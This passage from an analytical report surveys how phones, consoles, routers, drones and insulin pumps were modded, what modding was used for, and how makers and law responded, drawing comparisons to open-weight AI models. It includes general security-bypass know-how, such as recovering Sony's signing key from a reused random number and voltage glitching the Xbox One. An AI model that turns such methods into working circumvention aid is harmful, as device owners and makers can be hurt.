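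Routers differed from the other devices because owners did not have to break any protection to modify them. Linksys released its WRT54G home router at the end of 2002 with software built on Linux, whose licence requires companies to publish their changes. Linksys published the code in mid-2003 after programmers complained. The OpenWrt project started from that code in early 2004, and DD-WRT, which was easier for non-programmers, followed about a year later. Owners could install either through the router's own update page. The WRT54G is the closest of these devices to an open-weight model, since the maker had published the code and the router did not check who had altered it.

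The table below compares the cases. An "easy tool" is a tool that an owner could use without soldering or following a long list of technical steps. Dates for the consoles and the router are approximate. An asterisk marks a figure from a party with an interest in the result.

| Device and launch | Launch to first public break | Launch to easy tool | Devices modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, June 2007 | Under 3 months | About 4 months | Just above 5% to under 10% (2010, Flurry); 23 million, under 5% of devices sold (2013, Freeman\*); 0.04% of customers' devices (2025, Zimperium\*) |
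| Android phones, October 2008 | About 1 month | About 2 years | 0.25% with a rooting app (2014, Google\*); 5.6%, including by malware (2017); 0.25% of customers' devices (2025, Zimperium\*) |
| CyanogenMod, later LineageOS | Not applicable | Not applicable | 10 million, about 1% (2013, project's count\*); about 1.5 million (recent, project's count\*) |
| Xbox, November 2001 | A few months | About 16 months | No reliable figure |
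| Nintendo DS, November 2004 | A few months | 2 to 3 years | No reliable figure |
| PSP, December 2004 | About 5 months | About 6 months | No reliable figure |
| Wii, November 2006 | A few months | About 15 months | No reliable figure |
| Switch, March 2017 | About 13 months | About 15 months | No reliable figure |
| Linksys WRT54G, December 2002 | No lock to break; code public after about 7 months | About 2 years | No reliable figure |

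The gaps in the last column are unfortunate, because console makers had the most reason to worry about modding. Consoles that never went online sent no usage data, and neither did routers, so they had no equivalent of Flurry's software. Sales of modchips and flash cartridges are little help either, since many sellers didn't publish accounts.

### What made modding popular

Modding spread widely only once an easy tool existed, which in most of these cases took months and occasionally a couple of years. The people who made the tools easy were often not the ones who had found the flaw. Wang worked from other people's discoveries, Freeman needed convincing that he had any ordinary users, and the modchip sellers wanted to make money. A maker that watches only the experts will therefore underestimate how many people will soon be able to do the same thing.

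But ease alone did not make modding common. Rooting eventually took one tap on many Android phones, yet most owners outside China never did it. They could already install what they liked, so rooting offered them less than jailbreaking offered an iPhone owner in 2008, who couldn't copy and paste without it. Once Apple added such features itself, jailbreaking's remaining benefits appealed mainly to enthusiasts. The CyanogenMod users with abandoned phones, by contrast, put up with a fairly technical installation to get something their phone's maker had stopped providing.

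The repeated drop in Flurry's figures is the best evidence of how much users would give up to keep a jailbreak. Each time Apple released an update, an owner could have the new features or keep the jailbreak, but usually not both until hackers could jailbreak the new version. The jailbroken share fell by nearly half within a short time, even though these owners already had the skills and had once decided that jailbreaking was worth it. Some may have updated without realising what they would lose. Freeman's explanation was that people wanted the new features. If he was right, a large share of jailbreakers were only mildly attached to jailbreaking.

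Console owners similarly risked losing online services by modifying their devices. That could remove the main reason for owning an Xbox for someone who played against friends over the internet, though it made no difference to someone who played alone. Flash cartridges avoided most of this risk because owners could remove them. When a modification was easy to undo, owners could try it without first deciding whether it was worth the risk.

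## What did people use modified devices for?

People used modified devices to run unapproved software, from media players and keyboards to copied games. Makers worried most about copied games and apps. Piracy became a major use of most of these devices, and on one console it was almost the only use. On iPhones, the best early figure suggests that a large minority of jailbreakers pirated software.

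### Piracy on jailbroken iPhones

Pinch Media, which supplied analytics software to iPhone developers, began detecting jailbroken phones after some developers saw far more users than Apple's sales reports could explain. AppAdvice's *How Bad Is Piracy In The App Store?* (2009) reports that by October 2009 the company had data from about 4 million jailbroken devices, and that about 38% of them had run a pirated app. The company thought this estimate was low, because pirates took steps to avoid detection. Pingie's *Pinch Media Talks Piracy in the App Store* (2009) reproduces the company's remark that someone who jailbreaks a phone does not necessarily steal apps.

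Pinch's chief executive, Greg Yardley, told Gamasutra that about 8% of the iPhone app market used the software. It presumably missed anyone who pirated only apps without it, which would make the 38% figure too low. But pirates tended to install apps in bulk, so they were more likely than other jailbreakers to have an app that used it, which would make the figure too high. Nobody seems to have measured either error, so 38% is only a rough estimate.

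Flurry estimated at about the same time that 5% to 10% of iPhones were jailbroken. If 38% of those had run a pirated app, pirates made up only 2% to 4% of iPhone owners, but they could still be nearly all of a game's players. Bram Stolk, an independent developer, had sold 45 copies of his $1.99 game when he detected 1,114 being played. Another studio, Fishlabs, put piracy of its racing game at 96% on the day of release and 80% three weeks later. These figures are compatible with Flurry's because a pirate who installs dozens of games counts as a player of each one.

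Piracy was most common in China, Russia, Brazil and Mexico, and least common in the United States, Britain and Japan. AppAdvice noted that the rate was higher where incomes were lower. Yardley doubted that poverty was the reason, since iPhones were expensive everywhere. He said Apple had not sold the phone in many of the high-piracy countries until shortly before, so every iPhone there had been jailbroken and its owner could play only pirated games.

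Many pirates said they were only trying an app before buying it. Pinch found that 0.43% of people who used a pirated app went on to buy it, compared with 7.4% of those who used a free "Lite" version. This is good evidence that pirates rarely paid afterwards, but the comparison is a little unfair because Lite users have to pay to get the rest of the app, while pirates already have all of it. Yardley didn't believe that pirates would have bought the games, and thought the clearer loss was the cost of running servers for people who hadn't paid.

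### Modified apps on unmodified phones

In 2010, pirating iPhone apps required jailbreaking, according to Gizmodo. It no longer does, and Android owners never had to root their phones to pirate apps. Many people now get modded apps, which a third party has altered without the developer's permission.

In *ModZoo*, Saavedra, Dutta and colleagues (2024) identified 423 Android markets that offered modified apps. Between September and December 2022, they collected 146,162 apps from 13 of the most popular markets. About 5% were paid apps offered for free. That share understates how much these markets give away, because many apps are free to install but charge for extras. The most common modification was "mod money" (19,206 apps), followed by "unlimited money" (7,202). Only 289 apps were listed as "no ads". The nine largest categories were all types of game.

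Users did not always get what the markets promised. The researchers tried 28 modded versions of ten very popular apps and games. The modded Candy Crush Saga had the promised infinite lives, but the modded TikTok did not have the promised coins. Antivirus engines flagged 8.6% of the apps with altered code as malicious, compared with 0.9% of the official versions still on Google Play. Somebody had changed the advertising identifier in about a fifth of the modded apps that had one, probably to collect the ad revenue.

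*iOSModZoo* (2026), the iPhone equivalent, also from Cambridge, found 89 unofficial markets and followed the nine most popular for 11 months, collecting more than 40,000 apps. Of the modded apps, 29% were pirated paid apps, with a reported 1.12 billion downloads across just three markets. None of this required a jailbreak. The markets had signed 78% of the modded apps with enterprise certificates, which Apple issues for companies to install their own software on employees' phones.

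The download figure needs some caution, because one person can download many apps, or the same app several times, and a market that sells advertising has a reason to exaggerate. But even if nine tenths of the downloads never happened, more than 100 million would remain, at a time when hardly anyone was still jailbreaking. Apple's success against jailbreaking therefore did not end piracy, the use that developers feared most, because pirates found another way to install apps.

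Both studies count the apps on offer rather than the people using them. They cover only markets that deal in modded apps, which would have excluded F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, so they can't show how much unofficial software is pirated overall. Some unofficial stores exist because their customers can't use the official one. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (Khanlari and Rahmati, 2026) studied iPhone stores that serve people in Iran, whom US sanctions and local censorship shut out of Apple's App Store.

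### Do hobbyists break the lock for the pirates?

Console hackers have long argued that piracy is a side effect of their work. They say that people who want to run Linux or homebrew break the lock, and people who want free games then take advantage of the break. Michael Steil, who had helped bring Linux to the Xbox, made this argument in December 2010 as a guest in *Console Hacking 2010*, a talk by the hacker group fail0verflow (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010). His main slide came from *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard*, a talk by Steil and Domke (2007).

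In *17 Mistakes Microsoft made in the Xbox Security System*, Steil (2005) observed that Microsoft used one lock to keep out Linux, homebrew and copied games. He warned that with such a lock "groups with different goals will unite". He advised finding out what each group wanted and giving it as much of that as the company could.

The Xbox case supports Steil fairly well. According to his article, reproduced in full on XboxDevWiki, the Linux team had a working hack based on a saved game in January 2003. It then spent months looking for a way to let owners run Linux without letting them run copied games. The team contacted Microsoft, which ignored it. In July the team released the hack with a lockout against other uses, expecting someone to remove the lockout eventually.

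Hackers had broken 11 of the 12 devices on the 2007 slide. The slide gives Linux or homebrew as the motive for ten of these hacks and piracy for one, the PlayStation 2. For nine of the ten, it also lists a side effect the maker would not have wanted, usually piracy. Steil overstated the case in his blog post *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) when he wrote that piracy was not the motive for any hack in the table, since his own table gives it as the motive for the PlayStation 2.

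A bigger problem is that the table leaves out hacks of a console's disc drive, which let the console play copied discs but not run homebrew. Pirates had chips for this on the Wii almost from the start, about a year before hackers fully broke the console, according to the transcript of *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010). One speaker said the Xbox 360's drives were "completely hacked" too, but he did not count the whole console as broken, because "we don't care about piracy". A defender of Steil's argument conceded in the blog post's comments that piracy was the motive for the 360 drive hack. Counting only hacks that run homebrew makes homebrew more likely to appear as the usual motive.

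Sony originally let owners install Linux on the PlayStation 3, and for more than three years nobody broke the console's security. Sony left the feature out of a new model in September 2009, then removed it from existing consoles in April 2010 through an update that owners needed for online play. That August, a company began selling a USB device that let the console run copied games. Steil counts 12 months from when Sony closed the system with the new model to when it was broken, about as long as the Xbox 360's security had lasted.

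This is suggestive, but it is only one case, and the PlayStation 3 also had one of the more elaborate security systems in the table. The first successful hack came from a company, and Steil accepts that piracy seems to have been a key motive. Several commenters doubted that anyone could have developed and manufactured the device in the few months after April. If they are right, work on it began before Sony removed Linux from existing consoles, though possibly after the new model came out. Allowing Linux may have kept skilled hobbyists from trying to hack the console, leaving pirates to do the work themselves. That would explain why the hack was delayed, but it would not have protected the console permanently.

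The hackers' own later verdict was less flattering to homebrew. fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015* describes three consoles on which the group had worked:

| Console | What the group did | Who used the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wii | Released the break and built tools for homebrew | A large homebrew community, with pirates benefiting from its work |
| PlayStation 3 | Released the break and left the rest to others | For practical purposes, only pirates |
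| Wii U | Tried to find Linux developers before releasing anything | Few developers came forward; others released breaks, and piracy quickly became a main use |

For the PlayStation 4, the group decided to publish its work on Linux but not its method of breaking the console's security. It reasoned that pirates had no use for Linux on a console but needed research on Sony's own software.

Even the Wii's homebrew community was small relative to sales. The group counted one million users of its Homebrew Channel, a program for launching unofficial software, compared with 73 million consoles sold, or about 1.4%. Some of those users were presumably also pirates.

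The best evidence from users themselves is a survey of two online Xbox communities in *Outlaw Community Innovations* (Schulz and Wagner, 2008). Its 2,256 respondents modified their consoles mainly to add functions, but fun and piracy were motives too. Those who wrote homebrew did it largely because they enjoyed the work. People who answer a survey on a hacking forum are probably keener on homebrew than people who paid a shop to install a modchip, and some respondents may not have wanted to admit to piracy.

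Steil's claim therefore describes who broke many of the devices better than it describes who used them afterwards. The people who broke them had to be skilled and curious, while later users only had to want free games. Homebrew seems to have remained a major use only where people made software worth running, as they did on the Wii.

### Drones and insulin pumps

Piracy costs companies money, but drone owners who remove flight limits can injure people, and truck owners who disable diesel emissions controls can pollute the air.

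DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, built its software with a height limit and no-fly zones around airports and other sensitive sites. By 2017 owners had worked out how to switch these off, and a company called Coptersafe was selling modifications that did so. Some professional pilots had permission to fly in places the software still blocked. A modification that let them fly there would also let a reckless owner fly near a runway, and there is no reliable count of how many owners were in each group. In January 2025 DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, so owners there no longer need a modification to fly in those areas.

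People with type 1 diabetes modified insulin pumps to get a treatment they could not yet buy. An ordinary pump delivers insulin at rates its wearer programs and has to keep correcting. Some older Medtronic pumps had a security weakness that let another device control them by radio. Patients used this weakness to connect a pump to a glucose sensor and a small computer that adjusted the dose every few minutes. Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and others published a design called OpenAPS in 2015. US regulators approved the first commercial system of this kind, also from Medtronic, in September 2016. In 2023 they cleared Tidepool Loop, which was developed from an app that patients wrote for themselves.

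A randomised trial by Burnside and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2022) tested the patients' software on 97 people. After adjustment, those who used it spent 14 percentage points more of the day in the target glucose range than the comparison group, and nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. The trial used a pump designed for wireless control, so it is evidence for the software, not for the hacked pumps.

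The hacked pumps carried risks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against unauthorised systems in May 2019, after one gave a patient too much insulin. A month later Medtronic recalled the older pumps, because a stranger nearby could have changed someone's dose using the same weakness that let patients modify them. Some patients had been seeking out these pumps because of that weakness.

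### From shares of use to harm

All of these patients used a pump in a way its maker had not approved, and many were probably healthier as a result, so the rate of unapproved use is not a measure of harm. It shows only how common such use is. Estimating harm also requires knowing how much damage each use does and what would have happened without the modification.

The second of these is hard to establish even for piracy, where the damage is only financial. Saavedra and colleagues put the lifetime revenue of the pirated Android apps at $2.28 billion by multiplying each app's price by its installations from Google Play. That figure estimates what the official versions earned, not how many more copies would have sold without piracy. Researchers at the same university later surveyed 717 developers whose apps had been modded. Light Blue Touchpaper's *App-solutely Modded* lists missed purchases,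 lower advertising revenue, extra support requests and damaged reputations among the developers' losses. The researchers had contacted 27,000 developers, and the few who replied may have been those with the most to complain about.

With drones, the damage from a single use can matter more than how common the use is. In January 2025, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and put it out of service for several days during a major wildfire. The pilot's lawyers said he had relied on the drone's no-fly feature, so the collision apparently required no modification. Even if 99% of flights by modified drones were harmless, the other 1% would still matter to aircraft crews. Similarly, a few users of altered AI models could account for most of the harm.

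## Which technical and commercial measures held device modding back?

Manufacturers made modding harder with hardware locks, updates, bans and remote checks. They also gave owners less reason to mod by allowing homebrew or copying the modders' best features. Hackers eventually broke the security of nearly every popular console, but the Xbox One's lasted about 12 years, by which time Microsoft had stopped making the console. The PlayStation 3's lasted about four years, and people still disagree about why hackers broke it when they did.

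### A lock that starts in the chip

A locked device checks a program's digital signature before running it. The maker signs approved programs with a secret private key, and the device checks the signatures with a matching public key, which can't create new ones. The first program to run is stored in read-only memory inside a chip, where nobody can change it. It checks the second program before starting it, the second checks the third, and so on up to the games. The first program is called the root of trust because every later check depends on it.

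Nobody can change the root, so a mistake in it is permanent. The Nintendo Switch had such a mistake, and according to fail0verflow it was so obvious that several people found it independently. A mistake in a later program matters less because the maker can fix it with an update.

Extra security layers don't help if they check the wrong things. The PlayStation 3 had a hypervisor, a program that supervises the operating system, but bushing and colleagues found that it did not ensure that only approved code ran. Someone who took over the operating system could play copied games without attacking the hypervisor.

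### Updates and bans

An update can fix a flaw in devices people already own, if they install it. Makers encourage them to do so by requiring the latest software for new games and online play. Each iPhone update cut the share of jailbroken phones by nearly half for a while.

Updates did much less to hold back homebrew on the Wii. Nintendo released nine in three years, by bushing and colleagues' count, and only one added a real feature. Homebrew continued despite them. About 30 million consoles had a flaw in their startup code that updates could not fix.

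Owners can also go back to older software unless the device prevents it. An update to the Xbox 360 could permanently burn out tiny fuses in its processor, after which the console would not start earlier versions. The PlayStation 3 had no effective equivalent, so when Sony fixed the flaw that first let people play copied games, hackers used a leaked Sony repair program to reinstall the vulnerable software.

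A ban punishes modding instead of preventing it. In November 2009 Microsoft banned many modified Xbox 360s from Xbox Live, its online service. Press estimates ranged from 600,000 to a million consoles, but Microsoft confirmed only that the ban affected a "small percentage" of the service's 20 million members. The ban applied to the console, so opening a new account didn't restore access. But a banned console could still play games offline, including copied ones, and its owner could sell it to someone who didn't know about the ban.

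### Remote attestation on phones

To ban a modified device, a company has to recognise it, but modified software can send false information about the device. Remote attestation makes this harder. As the device starts, it records a fingerprint of the software it loads. A protected part of the chip signs this record with a key that the owner can't read, and an online service checks the signature.

Google offered Android developers such a check, called SafetyNet. Google's payment app, Android Pay, blocked rooted phones from its launch in 2015, and Pokémon Go and many banking apps later did the same. But early versions of SafetyNet relied mainly on software checks, which a rooted phone could fool. Magisk, a popular rooting tool released in 2016, could hide itself from any apps the owner chose.

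Google switched SafetyNet off in 2025 in favour of Play Integrity, which reports one of three levels of trust to an app's developer:

- Basic: the phone passes simple checks, but its owner may have unlocked the startup software.
- Device: the phone runs a version of Android that Google has certified. Since May 2025, phones with Android 13 or later have needed proof from the hardware that the startup software is locked.
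- Strong: on those same phones, the maker must also have supplied a security update within the past year.

The developer decides which level to require and what to do about phones that don't meet it. A game developer might put players on those phones in separate matches, while a bank might block its app from opening.

Modders still get around the hardware check. Some manufacturers' attestation keys have leaked, and a modified phone can use one to pass as unmodified. Google revokes the leaked keys it finds, so a workaround can suddenly stop working. Owners can still root their phones, but those who rely on a banking app have to keep fixing the workaround.

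Unlocking phones has also become harder. Samsung's One UI 8 update removed the option to unlock the startup software in 2025, and Xiaomi had already made owners apply and wait. Google still lets people unlock most Pixel phones. If, as amosbbatto estimates, LineageOS will soon run only on phones from brands with 7% of the market, locked startup software may limit custom Android more than attestation does. The two also reinforce each other, because owners who can still unlock their phones lose more apps when they do. Nobody seems to have measured how many people gave up rooting for either reason.

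### Did removing Linux get the PlayStation 3 hacked?

Until April 2010, PlayStation 3 owners could install Linux through a feature called OtherOS. Sony announced its removal in PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010), citing "security concerns" and warning that owners who refused the update would be unable to play online or use new games and Blu-ray films that required it. Steil later wrote in *Playstation 3 Hacking* that the console might never have been hacked if Sony had kept OtherOS.

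Hackers made three main breaks in the console's security in 2010, and the removal can't explain all of them equally well.

The first hack came in January 2010, before the update, when George Hotz, already known for unlocking the iPhone, announced that he controlled the PS3's memory and hypervisor. Slashdot's *PS3 Hacked?* quotes him as saying that the system had gone unhacked for three years, two months and 11 days. He got in through OtherOS, according to a newspaper article excerpted by Linux Today, so his work probably caused Sony to remove the feature from existing consoles. Steil argues that Hotz was reacting to the newer, slimmer model, which already lacked OtherOS, but some of Steil's commenters say that Hotz simply wanted to be first.

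The second was PSJailbreak, a USB device that a company began selling that August. It exploited the way the console handled USB devices, so it would have worked whether or not Sony had kept OtherOS. Its makers meant to sell it to people who wanted free games, and they would have had that motive either way.

The removal best explains the third break, which was also the most damaging. That December, fail0verflow showed how to calculate the private keys Sony used to sign software. A signature of this type depends on the private key k and a number m, which must be random and different each time. It consists of a number R, which depends only on m, and a number S:

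S = (e + kR) / m

Here e is a fingerprint of the signed program. The hackers knew e, R and S, but a single signature gives one equation with two unknowns, k and m, which nobody can solve. Sony had used the same m repeatedly. A second signature therefore gave a second equation with the same two unknowns, and subtracting one from the other removed k:

S₁ − S₂ = (e₁ − e₂) / m

This gives m, and substituting m into either equation gives k. The real calculation uses modular arithmetic, but the algebra is the same. Anyone with the private keys could sign a program so that the console accepted it as Sony's own. SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported that Hotz published the console's root key within days. Sony sued him.

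fail0verflow said the removal of OtherOS was its motive, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*. The group also claimed that nobody had seriously tried to hack the console before, The Escapist reported. The first claim is believable, since the same people had worked on the Wii for years. But they had an obvious reason to blame Sony for a break that was bound to help pirates. They had also built on PSJailbreak, using control of the operating system to make the console decrypt its own protected code. Without the company's device they would at least have needed another way in.

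The columnist Rob Fahey gave a more balanced account at the time, in GamesIndustry.biz's *Deep Insecurity*. He had no doubt that people had been attacking the console long before the removal, because selling modchips was a business. But he thought the most talented hackers had mostly left it alone until Sony provoked them, and that the people who wanted to sell piracy tools weren't skilled enough to break it alone. PSJailbreak is evidence against that last claim, unless its makers drew on Hotz's work.

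Removing OtherOS from the PlayStation 3 probably brought the third break forward, perhaps by a year or more, but keeping it would probably not have prevented piracy. Sony sold an official Linux kit for the PlayStation 2, and modchips that played copied games were still common.

An update in March 2011 closed the hole on consoles that installed it, and many modders had to stay on older software or find a console that still ran it. GamesIndustry.biz had been too pessimistic when it predicted that the damage would be almost impossible to repair because a secure redesign would stop existing games from working.

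### The Xbox One

Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who began working on Xbox security in 2011, explained the Xbox One's design in public talks in 2019. PC security usually protects the owner from outsiders, but with the Xbox One the owner was the likely attacker. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), console makers often sell the machine at a loss and earn the money back on games, so piracy threatens the whole business. Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600.

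This goal is modest and sensible, since hardly anyone would spend $600 to avoid buying a few games. But it works only if every owner has to pay. JailbreakMe took skill to develop, but was then free for each user. Microsoft therefore had to make discoveries difficult and also limit how much one discovery could help other owners.

The designers trusted only the main processor, whose circuits were too small for an ordinary attacker to alter. They assumed that an owner could tamper with everything outside it, including the hard drive, the disc drive and even the working memory. The protections were layered:

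- A separate security processor checked each stage of startup, and fuses prevented a return to older software.
- Each secret key was available only at the stage that needed it, so taking over a later stage did not reveal the earlier keys.
- The processor decrypted a game, then encrypted it again with a different key before putting it in working memory.
- Updates replaced the system files whole, so switching the console off and on returned it to a known state.

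The apps, the operating system and the hypervisor also had separate protection. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), breaking one version of any of these did not let an attacker decrypt or run later updates. Microsoft could therefore replace a broken layer, but it could not replace the startup program in the security processor's read-only memory.

Microsoft also gave hobbyists an official way to run their own software. From 2016, anyone could pay a registration fee of about $19 and switch an ordinary Xbox One into developer mode. In that mode the console ran homebrew, including emulators for older machines, but not retail games, so it was no use for pirating them.

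In 2024 two hackers released Collateral Damage, an exploit that took control of the part of the Xbox system that runs apps. De Meo notes in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that developer mode already gave owners this control, and that the exploit did not allow piracy. A hobbyist could have had most of the benefit by using developer mode, for $19. One of the exploit's developers said in crtasm's discussion thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* that other researchers had managed to extract decrypted games, but extracting a game's files is not enough to play a copy on an ordinary console.

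Chen (2019) said in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that neither the Xbox One nor the PlayStation 4 had been cracked for piracy or cheating in almost six years on sale. This was true of the Xbox One, and remained true for years, but people had been playing copied games on PlayStation 4s with older software since about 2018.

The Xbox One's root of trust finally failed in March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss. He disturbed the chip's power supply at two precise moments during startup, causing the chip to skip a protection and then run his code. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the chance of each disturbance working at about 1%, so both worked about once in 10,000 attempts, and finding the right timing took vast numbers of restarts. Microsoft can't patch the flaw, but the attack works only on the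 original version of the console, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) considers it impractical for widespread use. According to Weston's *Hardening With Hardware* (2018), Microsoft had already added protection against this type of attack to a later model, the Xbox One X.

Breaking the root of trust would not necessarily get a modified console back online either. A commenter in crtasm's thread points out that Microsoft could still identify original 2013 consoles and treat them with suspicion.

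At least three things could explain why the Xbox One resisted hacking for so long. Its security was very good, developer mode satisfied many hobbyists, and most of its games also came out on PC, where pirates could copy them more easily. Comparing it with the PlayStation 4 doesn't show which of these mattered, because Sony's console differed in all three respects. It had more exclusive games, no developer mode for ordinary owners, and isolation between components that fail0verflow called mediocre.

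Developer mode can't explain why the console was secure early on, because it opened more than two years after the console went on sale, and hackers had broken most earlier consoles within that time. Gaasedelen's need to attack the chip itself also suggests that the design accounted for much of the console's security. Developer mode probably helped by reducing the number of skilled people who tried to hack it.

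### Giving people what they wanted

Apple gave ordinary owners many of the features they had jailbroken their phones to get, although it had no developer mode like Microsoft's. It added copy and paste in 2009, home-screen wallpaper and multitasking for other companies' apps in 2010, and a wireless hotspot in 2011. Later that year it introduced a new notification system, soon after hiring the developer of a popular jailbreak program that did something similar. It added quick access to settings in 2013, support for other companies' keyboards in 2014 and a warmer screen colour at night in 2016. From 2015 Apple also let people install apps they had written themselves without paying for a developer account, but the apps stopped working after a week unless renewed.

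Apple was making the iPhone harder to jailbreak over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the fall in jailbreaking came from these features. Searches for jailbreaking peaked in 2012, when usable jailbreaks were still common and Apple had already added several of the most popular features. This suggests that demand was falling before usable jailbreaks ran out. The added features did not replace jailbreaking for people who wanted free apps.

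Sometimes another company removed the reason for modding. In 2006 a modified Wii was a cheap way to get a small computer under the television. By 2013 a Raspberry Pi, a bare computer of roughly the same power, cost $25 and came without a lock. fail0verflow's *The future of console homebrew (and a shot of Espresso)* reports that the group broke most of the Wii U's security within about a month and shared its work with some 31 trusted people, mostly well-known homebrew developers, but none of them began building a homebrew platform. The group wasn't sure why. It thought cheap open devices were a large part of the reason, though it suggested that its own members might also just have become lazy or busy.

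### Which measures need continuing control?

Most of these measures work only while the maker controls something that the owner can't replace, either a chip or an online service.

| Measure | What the maker has to control | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and signed software | The chip | Xbox One | Switch, through a mistake in the root; PlayStation 3, through badly made signatures |
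| Updates | The official software, and something owners lose by refusing it | iPhone | Wii |
| Bans | An online service that owners value | Xbox 360 players who went online | Anyone who played offline |
| Remote attestation | A chip and an online service | Android banking apps | Phones using leaked keys |
| Official route for homebrew | Usually a lock that separates homebrew from paid games | Xbox One, probably | PlayStation 2 pirates |
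| Copying popular features | Nothing on the modified device | iPhone, probably | People who wanted free apps |

Developer mode still depended on a lock. Microsoft could let people run homebrew safely because the rest of the system kept them away from the games. OtherOS had the same purpose but a weaker barrier, which Hotz got through. Copying popular features is the only measure in the table that doesn't require control over the device, so it is also the only one that could work unchanged for something like a downloaded model.

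### What owners, repairers and researchers lost

Sony's removal of OtherOS hurt people who had done nothing wrong. The US Air Force had bought 1,700 PlayStation 3s to build a supercomputer, according to Digital Trends. A laboratory could keep its existing consoles running by refusing the update, but it could not replace a broken one with the new model, which did not officially support Linux. Home users had to choose between Linux and online play, although Sony had advertised both. US buyers sued, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $3.75 million settlement in 2018, as Courthouse News' *PlayStation Settlement* reported. The court's order in *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2018) gave the lawyers $1.25 million of this for fees and costs. Sony admitted no wrongdoing.

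Hardware checks also hinder repairs. Several consoles pair the disc drive with the main circuit board, so an independent repairer can't simply fit a working drive from another machine. On phones, attestation rejects software that Google hasn't certified, even when it is secure. GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for security, fails the device level of Play Integrity, while some phones that have gone years without a security update pass it. Google says developers need a way to detect fraud and cheating, and that they choose how strict to be. Blocking downgrades to older software also protects owners, because a thief could otherwise reinstall a version with known flaws.

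The Entertainment Software Association's *Long Comment Regarding a Proposed Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. 1201*, submitted to the US Copyright Office in 2015, dismissed the reported harms to repair, research and homebrew as minor or hypothetical. The association, which represents console makers, argued that a console can't distinguish homebrew from a pirated game once somebody has broken the console's lock, since running either takes the same steps.

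The trade body was right about most consoles whose locks had been broken, and fail0verflow's experience with the PlayStation 3 supports its argument. But that argument applies only when owners have to break the lock to run homebrew. A year later, Microsoft opened developer mode, which let owners run homebrew with the lock intact.

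## What did law and enforcement achieve against device modding?

Lawsuits and prosecutions shut down some suppliers of modding tools and financially ruined at least one person, but someone else usually kept a similar tool available. Nobody has measured how many people the law deterred from modding. There is better evidence about what happened to a tool after its supplier lost in court.

### What section 1201 bans

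The main American law against modding is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. It protects technical locks on copyrighted works, which include the software in a console or phone. The text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, bans two things separately:

- Circumvention: bypassing, removing or disabling a lock that controls access to a work, without the copyright owner's authority.
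- Supplying tools: making, importing, selling or giving away a tool whose main purpose is circumvention, which has little other commercial use, or which the supplier markets for circumvention.

An owner can violate the ban on circumvention without copying anything. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. These exemptions do not cover supplying tools, so an owner may have a clear right to jailbreak a phone using a tool that its provider has no clear right to supply. A permanent exception lets programmers share some methods of making separately written programs work together, but in 2010 the Register found that jailbreaking an iPhone did not fit its exact terms.

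A copyright owner who sues can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device sold, so someone who sold 1,000 modchips could owe $200,000 to $2.5 million. Criminal penalties, of up to five years in prison for a first offence, apply only to people who break the law wilfully and for financial gain. The early iPhone jailbreakers worked largely for credit and fun, so they would have been much harder to prosecute than modchip sellers.

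### Why owners may jailbreak a phone but not a console

The Librarian first exempted phone jailbreaking in July 2010, at the request of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Apple had argued that jailbreaking infringed its copyright and that its checks on apps protected customers. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2010), a typical jailbreak changed fewer than 50 bytes out of more than 8 million. The Register considered this fair use because owners made the change privately, on their own phones, to run other people's apps. Apple also feared for its reputation, but the Register did not think copyright law exists to prevent that kind of harm.

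EFF pointed out at the time that Apple could still resist jailbreaking by technical and contractual means, as it went on to do.

The exemption had little visible effect on how many people jailbroke their phones. Millions of owners had already done so while Apple maintained that it was unlawful, and the share of phones that were jailbroken rose only slightly, if at all, in the year after the decision. Apple does not seem to have sued anyone merely for jailbreaking a phone, so most owners probably had little fear of the law even before the exemption.

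Other devices followed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* sets out the rules now in force, which include these:

| Device | What the owner may break the lock to do | First allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | Run lawfully obtained apps, or remove software | 2010 (apps) |
| Smart televisions | Run lawfully obtained apps | 2015 |
| Cars, trucks and tractors | Diagnose, repair or lawfully modify them | 2015 |
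| Voice assistants | Run lawfully obtained apps, or remove software | 2018 |
| Routers | Run lawfully obtained software | 2021 |
| Game consoles | Repair or replace the disc drive, then restore the lock | 2021 |

EFF asked for a console exemption in 2012, with support from Andrew Huang, who had hacked the original Xbox. The Register refused. She reasoned in the Federal Register (2012) that a phone's lock protected only the phone's own software, whereas a console's lock also protected the games, which could cost millions of dollars to make. Console makers had shown her modding packages that came with programs for playing pirated games. EFF replied that its exemption would cover only lawful software, but this did not persuade her because it did not address what people would actually do.

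She was probably right about piracy, given what happened on the PlayStation 3, but some of Sony's evidence was weak. Sony removed OtherOS in April 2010, about nine months before Hotz published the console's root key. Yet it told her that it had no choice but to remove OtherOS after hackers published the keys, because piracy rose at once and sales of legitimate software "declined dramatically". The rise in piracy may have been real, but it can't have been the reason for the removal. The console makers also claimed that fewer than 2,000 people had ever used OtherOS, which is surprisingly few given that the US Air Force alone had bought 1,700 consoles.

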